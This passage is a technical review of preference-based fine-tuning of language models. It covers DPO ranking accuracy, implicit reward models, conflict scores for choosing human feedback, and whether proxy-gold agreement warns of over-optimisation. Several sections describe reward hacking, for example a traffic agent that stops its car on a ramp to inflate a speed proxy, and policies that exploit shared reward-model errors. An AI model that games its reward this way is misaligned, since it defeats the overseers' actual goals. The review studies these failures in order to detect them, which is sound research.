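Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, three times each. They sorted 1,000 training pairs by whether the reference policy and the current policy ranked them correctly. Pythia's loss fell steadily, but when its held-out loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs ranked incorrectly at the start. It had mostly widened the margin on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

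The loss formula shows how this can happen. Let c be the reference policy's log-likelihood gap in favor of the rejected response, and m the current policy's gap in favor of the preferred one. The loss for the pair is −log σ(β(m + c)). The ranking is correct when m is at least zero, so the loss must fall to −log σ(βc) or below. Every pair starts at a loss of 0.69. With β = 0.1, the ranking flips at a loss of 0.64 if c is 1, at 0.31 if c is 10, and only at 0.007 if c is 50. By that point in the last case, the weight on the pair's update has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.007, so the pair contributes very little gradient to complete the correction. The pairs that were hardest to flip were also much longer than the easy ones.

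Some of these pairs should not flip. If three quarters of raters prefer y_w and β is 0.1, the optimal policy shifts the gap by about 11, so a pair with c = 50 stays in the wrong order even after perfect training. We therefore can't tell from a wrong raw ranking alone whether the policy is behaving correctly under the penalty or training stopped short of the optimum.

Yang and colleagues go further and argue that DPO and RLHF no longer optimize the same objective when the optimal policy gives the preferred response a lower likelihood. The algebra does not support this. Rafailov and colleagues' substitution uses only differences in implicit reward, which are correct whatever the order of the raw likelihoods. Chen and colleagues' formula also gives the same optimum for both methods. But Yang and colleagues are right that a policy can lower its DPO loss while still giving rejected responses the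 higher likelihood, and that the shrinking weight makes it hard to leave this state.

### Ranking accuracy and the quality of answers

Chen and colleagues also compared ranking accuracy with win rate, the share of a model's responses that a judge prefers to a baseline's. GPT-4 judged 500 responses from Pythia 2.8B at successive points in DPO training. Early on, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the model's weights moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still declining. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues multiplied the reference policy's term in the loss by factors from 0 to 2. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction only when the factor was 1.25 or more, which gave the reference policy more influence than in ordinary DPO.

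Ranking accuracy and win rate can diverge because ranking accuracy concerns a fixed pair of responses, while win rate depends on what the policy writes. Suppose training lowers the probability of the preferred response from 0.02 to 0.01 and that of the rejected one from 0.03 to 0.001. The ranking is now correct, and the implicit reward also favors the preferred response. But the policy has become less likely to write either of them, and the total probability of all other responses has grown from 95% to 98.9%. The comparison does not measure the quality of those other responses. For the same reason, Wills and colleagues warn that their accuracy measure does not establish that a policy's answers have improved.

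Later variants of DPO give mixed evidence on whether correcting raw rankings helps. Yang and colleagues added a margin to the loss that pushes the model to give the preferred response the higher raw likelihood. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, this raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, from 28.9% to 32.6%. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does nearly the reverse, giving less weight to pairs that the implicit reward misorders. With the same starting model, this raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 33.1% to 34.6%, while giving such pairs more weight did worse than ordinary DPO.

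Both gains are small compared with the differences between experiments. On AlpacaEval 2, another set of prompts, ordinary DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 25.1% in Yang and colleagues' tests and 48.2% in *FocalPO*, although both experiments started from the same model and used the same preference data. Before training, every implicit reward is zero, so Chen and colleagues' misranked pairs were errors of raw likelihood, not of the implicit reward as *FocalPO* says.

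### How good are implicit rewards?

The theory supports the implicit reward only for a policy at its optimum. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares how well implicit rewards and explicit reward models work on responses outside the training data. An explicit reward model adds an output layer that turns the language model's internal representation of a response into a score. Both kinds started from the same language models and learned from the same preference pairs with the same loss.

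An implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. Razin and colleagues showed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward model told valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%, yet the language model behind it never produced a valid route. This result contradicts a popular explanation for the weakness of implicit rewards, that such a model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. The implicit reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed, and a tiny probability multiplied by a thousand can still be tiny.

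One proposed explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on exact wording. When an explicit reward model is updated, the score of a new response changes according to how closely the model's internal representation of that response resembles those of the training responses. In an implicit reward model, the change also depends on which tokens the responses share. Raising the reward of one response can therefore lower the reward of a paraphrase that uses different tokens.

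In a simple test, researchers used a few fixed responses to train explicit and implicit models to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement. Both kinds of model ranked those responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit models' accuracy was about 2%, far below chance, so they ranked nearly all the paraphrases in reverse. Their tau fell from 1 to about −0.96, although the meaning of the responses had not changed.

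More realistic tests gave less extreme results. The accuracies below are averages over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. "Changed wording" means paraphrases or translations for the chat models, and a different set of mathematics problems for the others.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Changed wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
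| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Changed wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit rewards trained on chat, however, did better than explicit ones on mathematics and code, which Razin and colleagues leave for future work to explain. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, the implicit reward of a DPO-trained Llama 3.1 8B ordered 55.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 68.0% for an explicit reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B and 70.0% for the best 8-billion-parameter model listed. These models learned from different data, so the comparison is less controlled than Razin and colleagues' experiments.

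The tau between implicit reward and proxy reward would be 1 at the optimum, but these results suggest that a real policy may fall well short because its training has not carried over to new wording. Razin and colleagues studied models fitted to preference pairs, not policies trained by reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning also works by changing token probabilities, so a similar weakness is plausible there.

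Limited capacity is another cause. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) notes that a policy with finitely many parameters can represent only some reward functions as implicit rewards. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a pass-or-fail reward with small β, where the ideal policy would raise the probabilities of all passing responses by the same factor, preserving their relative probabilities. If the network cannot represent that policy, training tends to concentrate probability on a few passing responses instead. The implicit reward then varies widely among responses with equal reward, which offers a way to detect the collapse.

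Very improbable text can also distort the log-ratio. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in ten million gains 4.6 in log-likelihood, while one that rises from 0.3 to 0.9 gains only 1.1. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) ran into this problem when scoring every possible one-token answer by the log-ratio between two language models, and had to reweight the scores to make them usable. Sampling responses from the current policy makes such extreme cases rarer. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) also warns of a mismatch when a model that learned its implicit reward from complete responses is used to score partial ones.

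### Which likelihood should a diagnostic use?

To test whether a policy has learned its proxy reward, one should rank the responses to each prompt by implicit reward, using the same reference policy as the KL penalty. Perfect training would give a tau of 1 at any β, so a lower value shows that the policy has not reached the optimum. Tau is useless at the start of training, when every implicit reward is zero and all pairs tie, and it stays noisy for some time afterwards. It also does not measure how far the policy has moved from the reference. The two optimal policies in the four-response example both have a tau of 1, although one has changed much more than the other. Plotting the log-ratio against the reward shows this difference, since at the optimum the points for each prompt lie on a line with slope 1/β.

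For DPO, this check is circular if it uses the policy's own implicit reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) shows that every policy is the KL-penalised optimum of its implicit reward, so the two agree perfectly by construction. The check therefore needs a ranking from a separate reward model or gold labels.

Raw likelihood shows which of several responses the policy is more likely to write. Chen and colleagues preferred it because people sample from the policy, not from its ratio to the reference. But its tau with the reward should be compared with the value expected of a well-trained policy, which is the tau between log π_ref + r/β and the reward on the same responses, rather than with 1. In the four-response example at β = 2, the expected tau is −1, so a measured tau of 0.67 would mean that the policy had moved further than the penalty should allow. Any score that counts conflicts between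 raw likelihood and reward, including the one in the next section, needs this baseline.

Showing that the reward itself is wrong still requires gold preference labels. When the implicit reward orders a pair differently from the gold labels, checking the proxy reward's order helps locate the fault. If the proxy orders the pair the same way as the implicit reward, the policy's order matches an error in the proxy. If the proxy agrees with the gold labels, it was right about that pair and the policy failed to learn it.

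## What does disagreement between policy and reward model tell us?

When a policy's likelihoods and the proxy reward rank the same responses differently, at least one ranking must differ from the gold preferences. The amount of disagreement therefore gives the minimum combined error of the two rankings without any gold labels, but it does not show which ranking contains the error.

### What disagreement proves

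Let d be the share of pairs that two rankings order differently. Without ties, d = (1 − tau)/2. The reasoning behind the first section's lower bound on policy-gold agreement also gives

d(policy, gold) + d(reward, gold) ≥ d(policy, reward)

Mathematicians call this the triangle inequality, because the distances between three points obey the same rule.

Suppose the policy-reward tau is −0.2, so d(policy, reward) is 0.6. Then at least one of the two rankings must disagree with the gold ranking on at least 30% of pairs, so its tau with gold is 0.4 or less. Both might have a tau of 0.4, or either one might match the gold ranking perfectly while the other has a tau of −0.2. The inequality holds for every prompt, so it also holds for averages over prompts, provided all three comparisons use the same responses.

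On each discordant pair, exactly one ranking is right, so the two rankings' accuracies on those pairs average 50%. On a concordant pair, both are right or both are wrong, and comparing them doesn't show which. If 60% of pairs are discordant, the average of the two overall accuracies can therefore be anywhere from 30% to 70%. If the policy-reward tau is 0.8, only 10% of pairs are discordant, and the average can be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

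In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) built an alarm on similar logic. Two graders compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers. One chose answer A 5 times, answer B 10 times and a tie 10 times, while the other chose them 4, 18 and 3 times. No possible answer key would make both graders more than 50% accurate on all three kinds of pair, so at least one had to fall short. Votes by human experts showed that both did. The alarm could not identify the weaker grader, because that depends on which answer key one assumes. It also would not have gone off if both graders had made the same mistakes, since complete agreement rules out no possible evaluation of the graders (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*).

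Disagreement may also be harmless. If people consider two responses equally good, the policy and the reward model can order them differently without either being wrong. And if a third ranking, such as one from gold labels, conflicts with both, the conflict alone does not prove that the labels are right.

### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between the policy and the reward model can make it more likely that both order a pair correctly, if their errors are independent. Suppose each orders 70% of pairs correctly. With independent errors, both are right on 49% of pairs and both are wrong on 9%, so they are right on 84% of the pairs on which they agree. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every pair but are right on only 70%.

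*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) combines several reward signals to choose training data for DPO, using a formula that treats the signals' errors as independent. Under this formula, two signals that each give a preference label an 80% chance of being correct jointly give it a 94% chance. If the signals shared all their errors, the correct figure would still be 80%. The paper's data show that independence depends on the pair of models. Differences in implicit reward between preferred and rejected responses were strongly correlated between Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, but only weakly correlated with the differences given by a separate reward model.

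*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they agree more often if they share a developer or architecture. On multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, random errors would coincide a third of the time, but two related Llama models chose the same wrong option 97% of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models also had more correlated errors.

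A reward model usually starts as a language model and keeps some of its tendencies. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* compared reward models built on Llama with ones built on Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while the Gemma-based ones favored words about relationships, such as "love". The log-probabilities of the original language models differed in the same way. When the researchers trained reward models on identical preference data, the difference narrowed early in training and then plateaued, and it took about 100,000 preference pairs to remove most of it. A policy and a reward model built on the same language model could therefore agree because of a bias that neither learned from human preferences.

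Adding more reward models does not necessarily help. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that groups of reward models with different pretraining seeds (the random starting points) generalised better than groups that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. But policies still exploited errors that all the models in a group shared.

### Which ranking is wrong?

Gold labels can settle this, and one needs them only for discordant pairs. The two rankings have the same accuracy on concordant pairs, so any difference in overall accuracy comes from the discordant ones. The share of discordant pairs on which the reward model is right is

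1/2 + (reward accuracy − policy accuracy) / 2d

Labels for a random sample of discordant pairs show which ranking is more accurate overall. For example, if the reward model is 70% accurate, the policy is 60% accurate and they disagree on 40% of pairs, the reward model is right in 62.5% of their disagreements. These labels don't measure either ranking's overall accuracy, because both could be wrong on many of the concordant pairs.

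When a policy that has not yet had reward training disagrees with the reward model, the policy should often be wrong, since the reward is meant to correct it. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, call this complementary knowledge, where the reward model has information that the policy lacks. They contrast it with shared ignorance, where neither model has enough information about the subject, so the reward may push the policy in the wrong direction.

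Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with questions about harmful activities. The policy gave a low probability to a reply that discouraged violence, and the reward model usefully corrected this by scoring the reply 3.48. The policy also gave a low probability to advice on hiding toxic waste, but the reward model scored that advice 3.91 because its training had not covered environmental damage. Both replies had a low probability and a high reward, so it is impossible to tell from those two numbers which reward is mistaken. They therefore propose sending all strong conflicts to people.

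In cases of "shared ignorance", at least one of the two rankings can still be right. In the toxic waste example, the policy appropriately assigned the harmful advice a low likelihood, even if only by accident. If both models had favored the advice, there would have been no conflict, and nobody would have reviewed it. Liu and colleagues consider agreement low-risk because they assume a strong starting policy, but that assumption is weakest where the two models share a bias.

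### The conflict score

Liu and colleagues measure conflict in two ways before reward training begins. One, which they call "Kendall-Tau Distance", is the ordinary Kendall tau between likelihood and proxy reward for the responses to one prompt. Higher values therefore mean more agreement, whereas a true Kendall distance counts discordant pairs and is zero for identical rankings.

The Proxy-Policy Alignment Conflict Score (PACS) applies to a single response:

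PACS(x, y) = | [r(x, y) − μ_r]/σ_r − [log π(y | x) − μ_π]/σ_π |

Here μ_r and σ_r are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards of the sampled responses to prompt x, and μ_π and σ_π are the same for their log-likelihoods. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation puts the two scores on a common scale. A PACS of 2 means the response's standardized reward and log-likelihood are two standard deviations apart.

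Take the four responses from the opening example, with the rewards given there, and suppose that their log-likelihoods run in nearly the opposite order.

| Response | Reward | Log-likelihood | Standardised reward | Standardised log-likelihood | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | −60 | 1.29 | −1.34 | 2.63 |
| B | 0.4 | −50 | −0.10 | −0.45 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.9 | −40 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| D | −1.3 | −30 | −1.49 | 1.34 | 2.84 |

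PACS singles out A, which has high reward but low likelihood, and D, which has the reverse. The tau of −0.67 alone would not show that these two responses cause most of the conflict.

Liu and colleagues justify comparing the two scores by saying that the optimal policy is proportional to exp(r). This omits the reference policy and β, and without them raw likelihood is a doubtful measure, as the previous section explained. Before reward training, the policy is the reference policy, so PACS measures how much the reward would change the existing ranking. The printed formula also uses total log-likelihood, so a good answer can register as a conflict merely because it is long.

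Standardising also discards the size of the differences. If all the responses to a prompt are safe and their rewards range only from 3.40 to 3.45, the formula still rescales those rewards to a standard deviation of 1. Meaningless variation in the reward can then produce the same PACS as a serious disagreement about a dangerous answer. Requiring a minimum spread in reward would screen out such prompts.

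### Choosing prompts for human feedback

Human feedback is costly, so each new comparison should improve the estimated reward as much as possible, a problem that Liu, Shi and Sun relate to the statistical design of experiments. *Targeting Misalignment* uses conflict to make the choice, in a method called SHF-CAS (selective human-in-the-loop feedback via conflict-aware sampling):

1. Sample N responses to each training prompt from the current policy.
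2. Compute tau between likelihood and proxy reward, and keep the prompt only if tau is below a chosen threshold.
3. Compute PACS for each response, and select the prompt with all its responses if their mean PACS exceeds a second threshold, δ.
4. If the selected responses exceed the labelling budget, keep those from the prompts with the highest mean PACS.
5. Collect human feedback on them and use it to retrain the reward model.
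6. Train the policy with the improved reward model, on the full set of prompts.
7. Repeat with the new policy and reward model until the budget runs out, no prompt qualifies or the number of rounds reaches its limit.

PACS scores individual responses, but the method selects whole prompts by their average. That average is close to a correlation in disguise. Let u and v be the standardised reward and log-likelihood of a response. Across a prompt's responses, the mean of u² is 1, the mean of v² is 1 and the mean of uv is their Pearson correlation, r. The mean squared difference is therefore

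mean of (u − v)² = 1 + 1 − 2r = 2(1 − r)

Mean PACS uses the absolute difference |u − v|, whose mean cannot exceed the square root of 2(1 − r), so a prompt can reach a threshold δ only if r is at most 1 − δ²/2. In practice the cut-off is stricter. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, their mean absolute value is only about 0.8 times their root mean square, which gives the last column below.

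| Threshold δ | Highest r that can pass | Typical cut-off for r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 1.2 | 0.28 | −0.13 |
| 1.4 | 0.02 | −0.54 |
| 1.5 | −0.13 | −0.77 |
| 1.6 | −0.28 | about −1 |

At a threshold of 1.6, only prompts with a correlation below −0.28 can pass, and most of those fail unless their rankings are almost completely reversed. The four-response example has a correlation of −0.89 and a mean PACS of 1.49, so it passes at 1.4 but not at 1.5. Steps 2 and 3 therefore test for much the same thing, and a simple threshold on r or tau would probably select similar prompts.

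### The experiments

Liu and colleagues tested the method on safety and helpfulness. Both tests used a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model as the policy and a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model as the reward model.

The safety experiments used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that gives two responses to each prompt, a judgment of which is safer, and labels drawn from 19 categories of harm. The policy was fine-tuned on seven categories and the reward model on eight, with one in common. Each model was therefore trained on harms that the other was not, and neither was trained on the remaining four or five categories. The helpfulness experiments used Anthropic's comparisons of helpful answers, with each model given 30% of the data and a 10% overlap in prompts.

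Other models stood in for people. For each task, a larger reward model served as the gold reward, and either that model or OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the extra labels. Liu and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt and ran one round with no limit on the budget. They compared conflict selection with three alternatives:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with the original proxy reward and no extra labels.
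- RSO, which samples responses and filters them by proxy reward.
- Random selection of as many examples as conflict selection had chosen at the same threshold.

The gold model for safety measures harm, so lower scores are better. Mean PACS and tau in these tables compare the finished policy with the gold reward, and come from the runs that used the gold model's labels.

**Safety (lower gold score is safer)**

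| Method | δ | Gold score | Gold score with GPT-4o labels | Mean PACS | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | – | 3.92 | – | 1.11 | 0.042 |
| RSO | – | 2.84 | – | 1.14 | 0.037 |
| Random | 1.4 | 2.27 | 2.04 | 0.063 | 0.0007 |
| Random | 1.5 | 2.29 | 1.89 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Random | 1.6 | −0.64 | −1.46 | 1.35 | 0.026 |
| Conflict | 1.4 | 1.59 | 1.31 | 0.0003 | 0.0019 |
| Conflict | 1.5 | 1.60 | 1.21 | 0.036 | 0.32 |
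| Conflict | 1.6 | −2.90 | −3.53 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

**Helpfulness (higher gold score is better)**

| Method | δ | Gold score | Gold score with GPT-4o labels | Mean PACS | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | – | −2.32 | – | 1.85 | 0.27 |
| RSO | – | −1.02 | – | 1.62 | 0.34 |
| Random | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 1.32 | 0.36 |
| Random | 1.2 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 1.17 | 0.42 |
| Random | 1.5 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 0.98 | 0.46 |
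| Conflict | 1.0 | 2.33 | 2.35 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Conflict | 1.2 | 2.31 | 2.18 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Conflict | 1.5 | 3.36 | 3.31 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

Conflict selection beat random selection in all 12 matched comparisons. This is the best evidence for conflict selection, because both methods used the same number of labels from the same source. PPO had no extra labels, so its low scores show little about how to choose them. The gain also appeared with GPT-4o labels, so it does not depend on training and testing with the same gold model.

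### Do the conflict measures explain the gains?

Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement at higher thresholds to the selection of more extreme conflicts, but random selection improved too. On safety, raising the threshold from 1.5 to 1.6 lowered the gold score by 4.50 points with conflict selection and by 2.93 with random selection, even though the random examples were fewer and no more extreme at 1.6. Something other than conflict must therefore explain much of that change, perhaps variation between training runs or a harmful effect of the larger label sets. The tables don't include error bars, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

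For helpfulness, policies with higher gold scores also tended to rank responses more as the gold model did. Across all 14 runs, including those with GPT-4o labels, the rankings by tau and by gold score disagree on only two of 91 pairs, a correlation of 0.96. Because tau here measures agreement between the policy and the gold model at the end of training, this result does not show that disagreement between the policy and the reward model at the start would have predicted the outcome.

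The relationship is much weaker for safety, where the same calculation gives 0.11, well within the range expected by chance for 14 items. PPO had the worst gold score, 3.92, with a tau of 0.042, while conflict selection at 1.4 had a much better score of 1.59 and a tau of only 0.0019. The sign of tau is also uncertain. The gold model gives harmful responses higher scores, so a safe policy should have a negative tau with it unless the scores are reversed first, and it is unclear whether Liu and colleagues reversed them.

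Their account of the trend also conflicts with their table. They write that tau falls slightly on the safety task as the threshold rises, because a safer policy leaves only subtle conflicts. In the table, tau rises from 0.0019 to 0.34 with gold-model labels and from 0.0007 to 0.11 with GPT-4o labels. Mean PACS does rise, as they say.

Some of the PACS values are hard to reconcile with the formula. A mean PACS of 0.0003 requires the standardised rewards and log-likelihoods to be almost identical, so tau should be close to 1, but it is 0.0019. The policy may have written the same answer nearly every time, in which case all the scores for a prompt would tie and both measures could be zero. On helpfulness, PPO's mean PACS of 1.85 implies an average Pearson correlation of −0.71 or lower, but its average tau is 0.27. Liu and colleagues may have standardised the scores with means and standard deviations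 from a different set of responses. The gold scores are unaffected, but the PACS columns are not reliable evidence about how conflict changes during training.

### Remove the conflicts or label them?

An earlier measure, SEAM, could tell which model was wrong. In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) first asked people to compare two policies' answers to 1,000 prompts. The reward model disagreed with people on about 40% of the pairs, even when the models were built on a version of Llama 2 ten times larger. Lu and colleagues then developed SEAM as an automatic score. For each prompt, they took a good reference answer and produced answers known to be worse, for example by asking GPT-4 to write them. If the reward model scored a worse answer higher, it had to be wrong.

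SEAM combines the size of each such error with the policy's length-normalised likelihood of writing the worse answer. Removing the 20% of prompts with the worst SEAM scores improved the trained policy by 4.5%, while removing a random 20% made no significant difference. Generating extra training data for the worst-scoring prompts worked better than for random prompts, and about as well as for all prompts.

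The printed formula has a flaw, however. The definition multiplies each error by the probability of the response, so that errors on likely responses count most. The practical version replaces this probability with a log-likelihood, which is more negative for unlikely responses. An error on a response with a normalised log-likelihood of −9 therefore worsens the score five times as much as an equal error at −1.8. This may partly explain why SEAM worked least well with worse answers from adversarial attacks, which change a text to fool a model and here produced very unlikely responses. (A later section explains why errors on improbable responses usually matter little.)

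Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) show in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* why pairs on which the policy and reward model disagree are valuable but risky training data. They prove that, in a simplified form of DPO, training on the pairs where the policy's implicit reward is furthest from the true reward takes less than half as many steps as training on random pairs. But when an imperfect reward model replaces the true reward, the same rule also selects pairs that the reward model has scored wrongly. In one example, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the policy's implicit reward put the correct answer 5.5 points ahead. The gap of 11.7 was nearly seven times the average, so the rule would have rated this mislabelled pair as excellent training data.

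Huang and colleagues solve this by preferring pairs with a large difference in reward but little difference in implicit reward, so that the policy has only a weak preference between the responses rather than one that contradicts the reward model. GPT-4 agreed with the reward model's labels more often on these pairs than on pairs chosen for strong conflict. This supports the idea that conflict can reveal reward errors, although the comparison was not with ordinary pairs. Deng and colleagues likewise give low priority to any pair on which one of their reward signals shows little or no preference for the chosen response. For several models, training on the top 10% of a dataset, ranked this way, raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 3 to 8 points compared with training on the full dataset.

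Removing conflicts takes less work than labelling them and works well for DPO, where a discarded pair has no further influence. But it discards cases in which the reward model would have corrected the policy. In reinforcement learning, removing conflicts leaves the reward model's mistakes in place, and the policy may encounter them again on other prompts. Labelling the conflicts can correct the reward model if the labels are good enough.

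Liu and colleagues' simulated labels came from a single model at a time, so they did not include disagreement between labellers. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used crowd workers' labels to train reward models for simulated control tasks. No method did better with comparisons on which plausible versions of the reward model disagreed than with random ones. In an experiment on language models, which the next section discusses, Ye and Benton also found no benefit from choosing responses by disagreement.

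## Does agreement fall before the policy gets worse?

A warning is useful only if it comes before the gold reward has fallen far. Reward-gold agreement tends to fall during training, and falls faster when the proxy is easier to exploit, but the experiments that have tracked it do not show that it falls before the gold reward does. Two other signals have given earlier warnings on coding tasks, though only for kinds of cheating the researchers already knew about.

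### Reward hacking despite a positive correlation

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this question in simulations rather than language models. They trained agents to control road traffic, set COVID restrictions, manage a diabetic patient's blood glucose and play the Atari game Riverraid, using nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards. With five of the nine, the true reward (their term for the gold reward) fell as agents got better at raising the proxy. Exploiting a flawed reward this way is called reward hacking.

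In one traffic simulation, cars joined a highway from a ramp. The true reward favored short journeys, but the proxy measured average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge the car they controlled into the traffic. Larger ones stopped it on the ramp, so the cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the stopped car's passengers stuck on the ramp.

A positive correlation between the proxy and true rewards does not rule out reward hacking. Pan and colleagues took two checkpoints for each network size, one from the first 1% of training and one with the highest proxy reward. They ran each policy 30 times and computed the Pearson correlation between the two rewards. The correlation was lower after training but usually still high, and hacking occurred anyway. The correlation was still informative, since proxies with a very high correlation produced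 no hacking and those with a negative one produced the most.

With only 30 runs, a measured correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.85. Conditions that vary by chance between runs may also have kept the correlation high. If heavy traffic lowers both rewards, they will rise and fall together across runs even when the agent's behavior improves one at the expense of the other. Differences between prompts inflate a pooled correlation in the same way. Two checkpoints are also too few to show whether the correlation fell before the true reward did.

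### Two settings with a stronger model as expert

Ye and Benton tracked agreement throughout the training of language models. They wanted to train models on tasks where expert feedback is good but scarce. They trained against a proxy until the policy over-optimised it, then collected new expert feedback, updated the proxy and continued. They used a stronger model in place of the expert, and its scores out of 100 served as the gold reward.

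| | Creative writing | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, also used as the proxy grader | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Expert | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Task | Write a 1,000-word story on a given topic | Plan the best first experiment for a research proposal |
| Prompts for training and evaluation | 500 and 150 | About 300 and 60 |
| Gain from training on expert scores | 39 points | 18 points |
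| Share of that gain from the original proxy | 8% | 39% |

Training directly on expert scores took around 100,000 graded responses. The original proxy was the policy's own model, given the expert's grading instructions. Training against this proxy raised the gold reward at first but led to over-optimisation within a few hundred steps.

Ye and Benton tried to improve the proxy in two ways. In one, they changed only its prompt, adding either a scoring rubric or examples of the expert's grading. Rubrics recovered up to about 35% of the possible gain in both settings, which for Haiku was no better than the original proxy. In the other, they fine-tuned the proxy on the expert's written critiques and scores, which recovered 80% to 100% of the gain for Qwen, depending on the amount of data, and all of it for Haiku.

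### Why agreement should predict improvement

A short derivation gives the link, mentioned earlier, between advantages and the change in gold reward. Let G(x, y) be the gold reward and J its average over prompts x and the policy's responses y:

J = E_x [ Σ_y π(y | x) G(x, y) ]

An update changes the probabilities but not G, so the change in J is

ΔJ = E_x [ Σ_y Δπ(y | x) G(x, y) ]

Now suppose the update changes each probability in proportion to the response's proxy advantage, A_proxy, so that Δπ = η π A_proxy for some small η. Substituting this gives

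ΔJ ≈ η E[G × A_proxy]

The proxy advantages for each prompt average zero. Subtracting the prompt's mean gold reward from G therefore changes nothing, and

ΔJ ≈ η E[A_gold × A_proxy]

If responses with above-average proxy scores also tend to have above-average gold scores, this product is positive and training should raise the gold reward.

Ye and Benton divide each prompt's average product by the standard deviations of its two sets of advantages, then average over prompts. This gives a prompt-averaged Pearson correlation between −1 and 1, which equals the within-prompt Pearson correlation of the rewards themselves.

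It is not a rank correlation, and the difference can matter. Suppose the policy writes five equally likely stories, and the proxy gives its highest score to one that the expert considers a disaster.

| Story | Proxy score | Gold score | Proxy advantage | Gold advantage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 10 | 20 | −40.8 | −816 |
| B | 70 | 64 | 10 | 13.2 | 132 |
| C | 60 | 62 | 0 | 11.2 | 0 |
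| D | 50 | 60 | −10 | 9.2 | −92 |
| E | 40 | 58 | −20 | 7.2 | −144 |

Six of the ten pairs are concordant, so tau is 0.2. Spearman's rho is 0, and the Pearson correlation is −0.63. The average product is −184, so by the formula, training on the proxy would lower the gold reward despite the positive tau. Rank statistics don't reflect that A is 48 points worse than the next-worst story, while the other four differ by only six points.

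Dividing by the standard deviations also discards the spread of the gold scores, which helps predict how much the policy will improve. When GRPO scales proxy advantages to a fixed spread, as it usually does, a correlation of 0.5 predicts twice as much improvement if the gold scores have a standard deviation of 10 points rather than 5.

The derivation relies on two doubtful assumptions: that updates are very small, and that each response's probability changes independently. In a real network, making one response more likely also changes the probability of others, including many that nobody has sampled.

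Ye and Benton also tried dropping the second assumption and using the gradient of the gold reward to estimate the effect of each actual update. These estimates were generally too optimistic, mostly predicting improvement even while the gold reward was falling. Around step 560 of one run, they did predict a decline, but a much smaller one than occurred. Ye and Benton suggest that quality can collapse suddenly, for example when stories become incoherent or far too long, whereas improvements are more gradual.

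### How agreement changed during training

Agreement between proxy and expert fell during training, and it tended to fall faster with proxies that were easier to over-optimise. In one comparison, two proxies for Qwen learned from the same amount of data, one from the expert's full critiques and the other only from its scores. The policy over-optimised against the scores-only proxy within 200 steps of every update. Each update sharply raised agreement on the responses the policy was then writing, but both agreement and gold reward dropped steeply again within a few hundred steps. The proxy trained on critiques was much more robust.

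Updating the proxy's prompt was less effective. After 350 steps of training Qwen, new rubrics and examples generally failed to return agreement to its starting level. With Haiku, over-optimisation happened more suddenly, and further updates of any kind often did little to restore agreement.

A positive correlation did not reliably mean that the policy was improving. In the later rounds of training Qwen with rubrics, it was sometimes positive while the gold reward fell. This resembles DPO training, where ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first but later diverged.

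The correlation was more useful for choosing between similar proxies. Rubrics with higher agreement at the start usually led to a higher peak in gold reward. The correlation was not reliable for comparing different kinds of proxy. Ye and Benton found example-based prompts with high agreement, but policies over-optimised against them faster than against rubrics.

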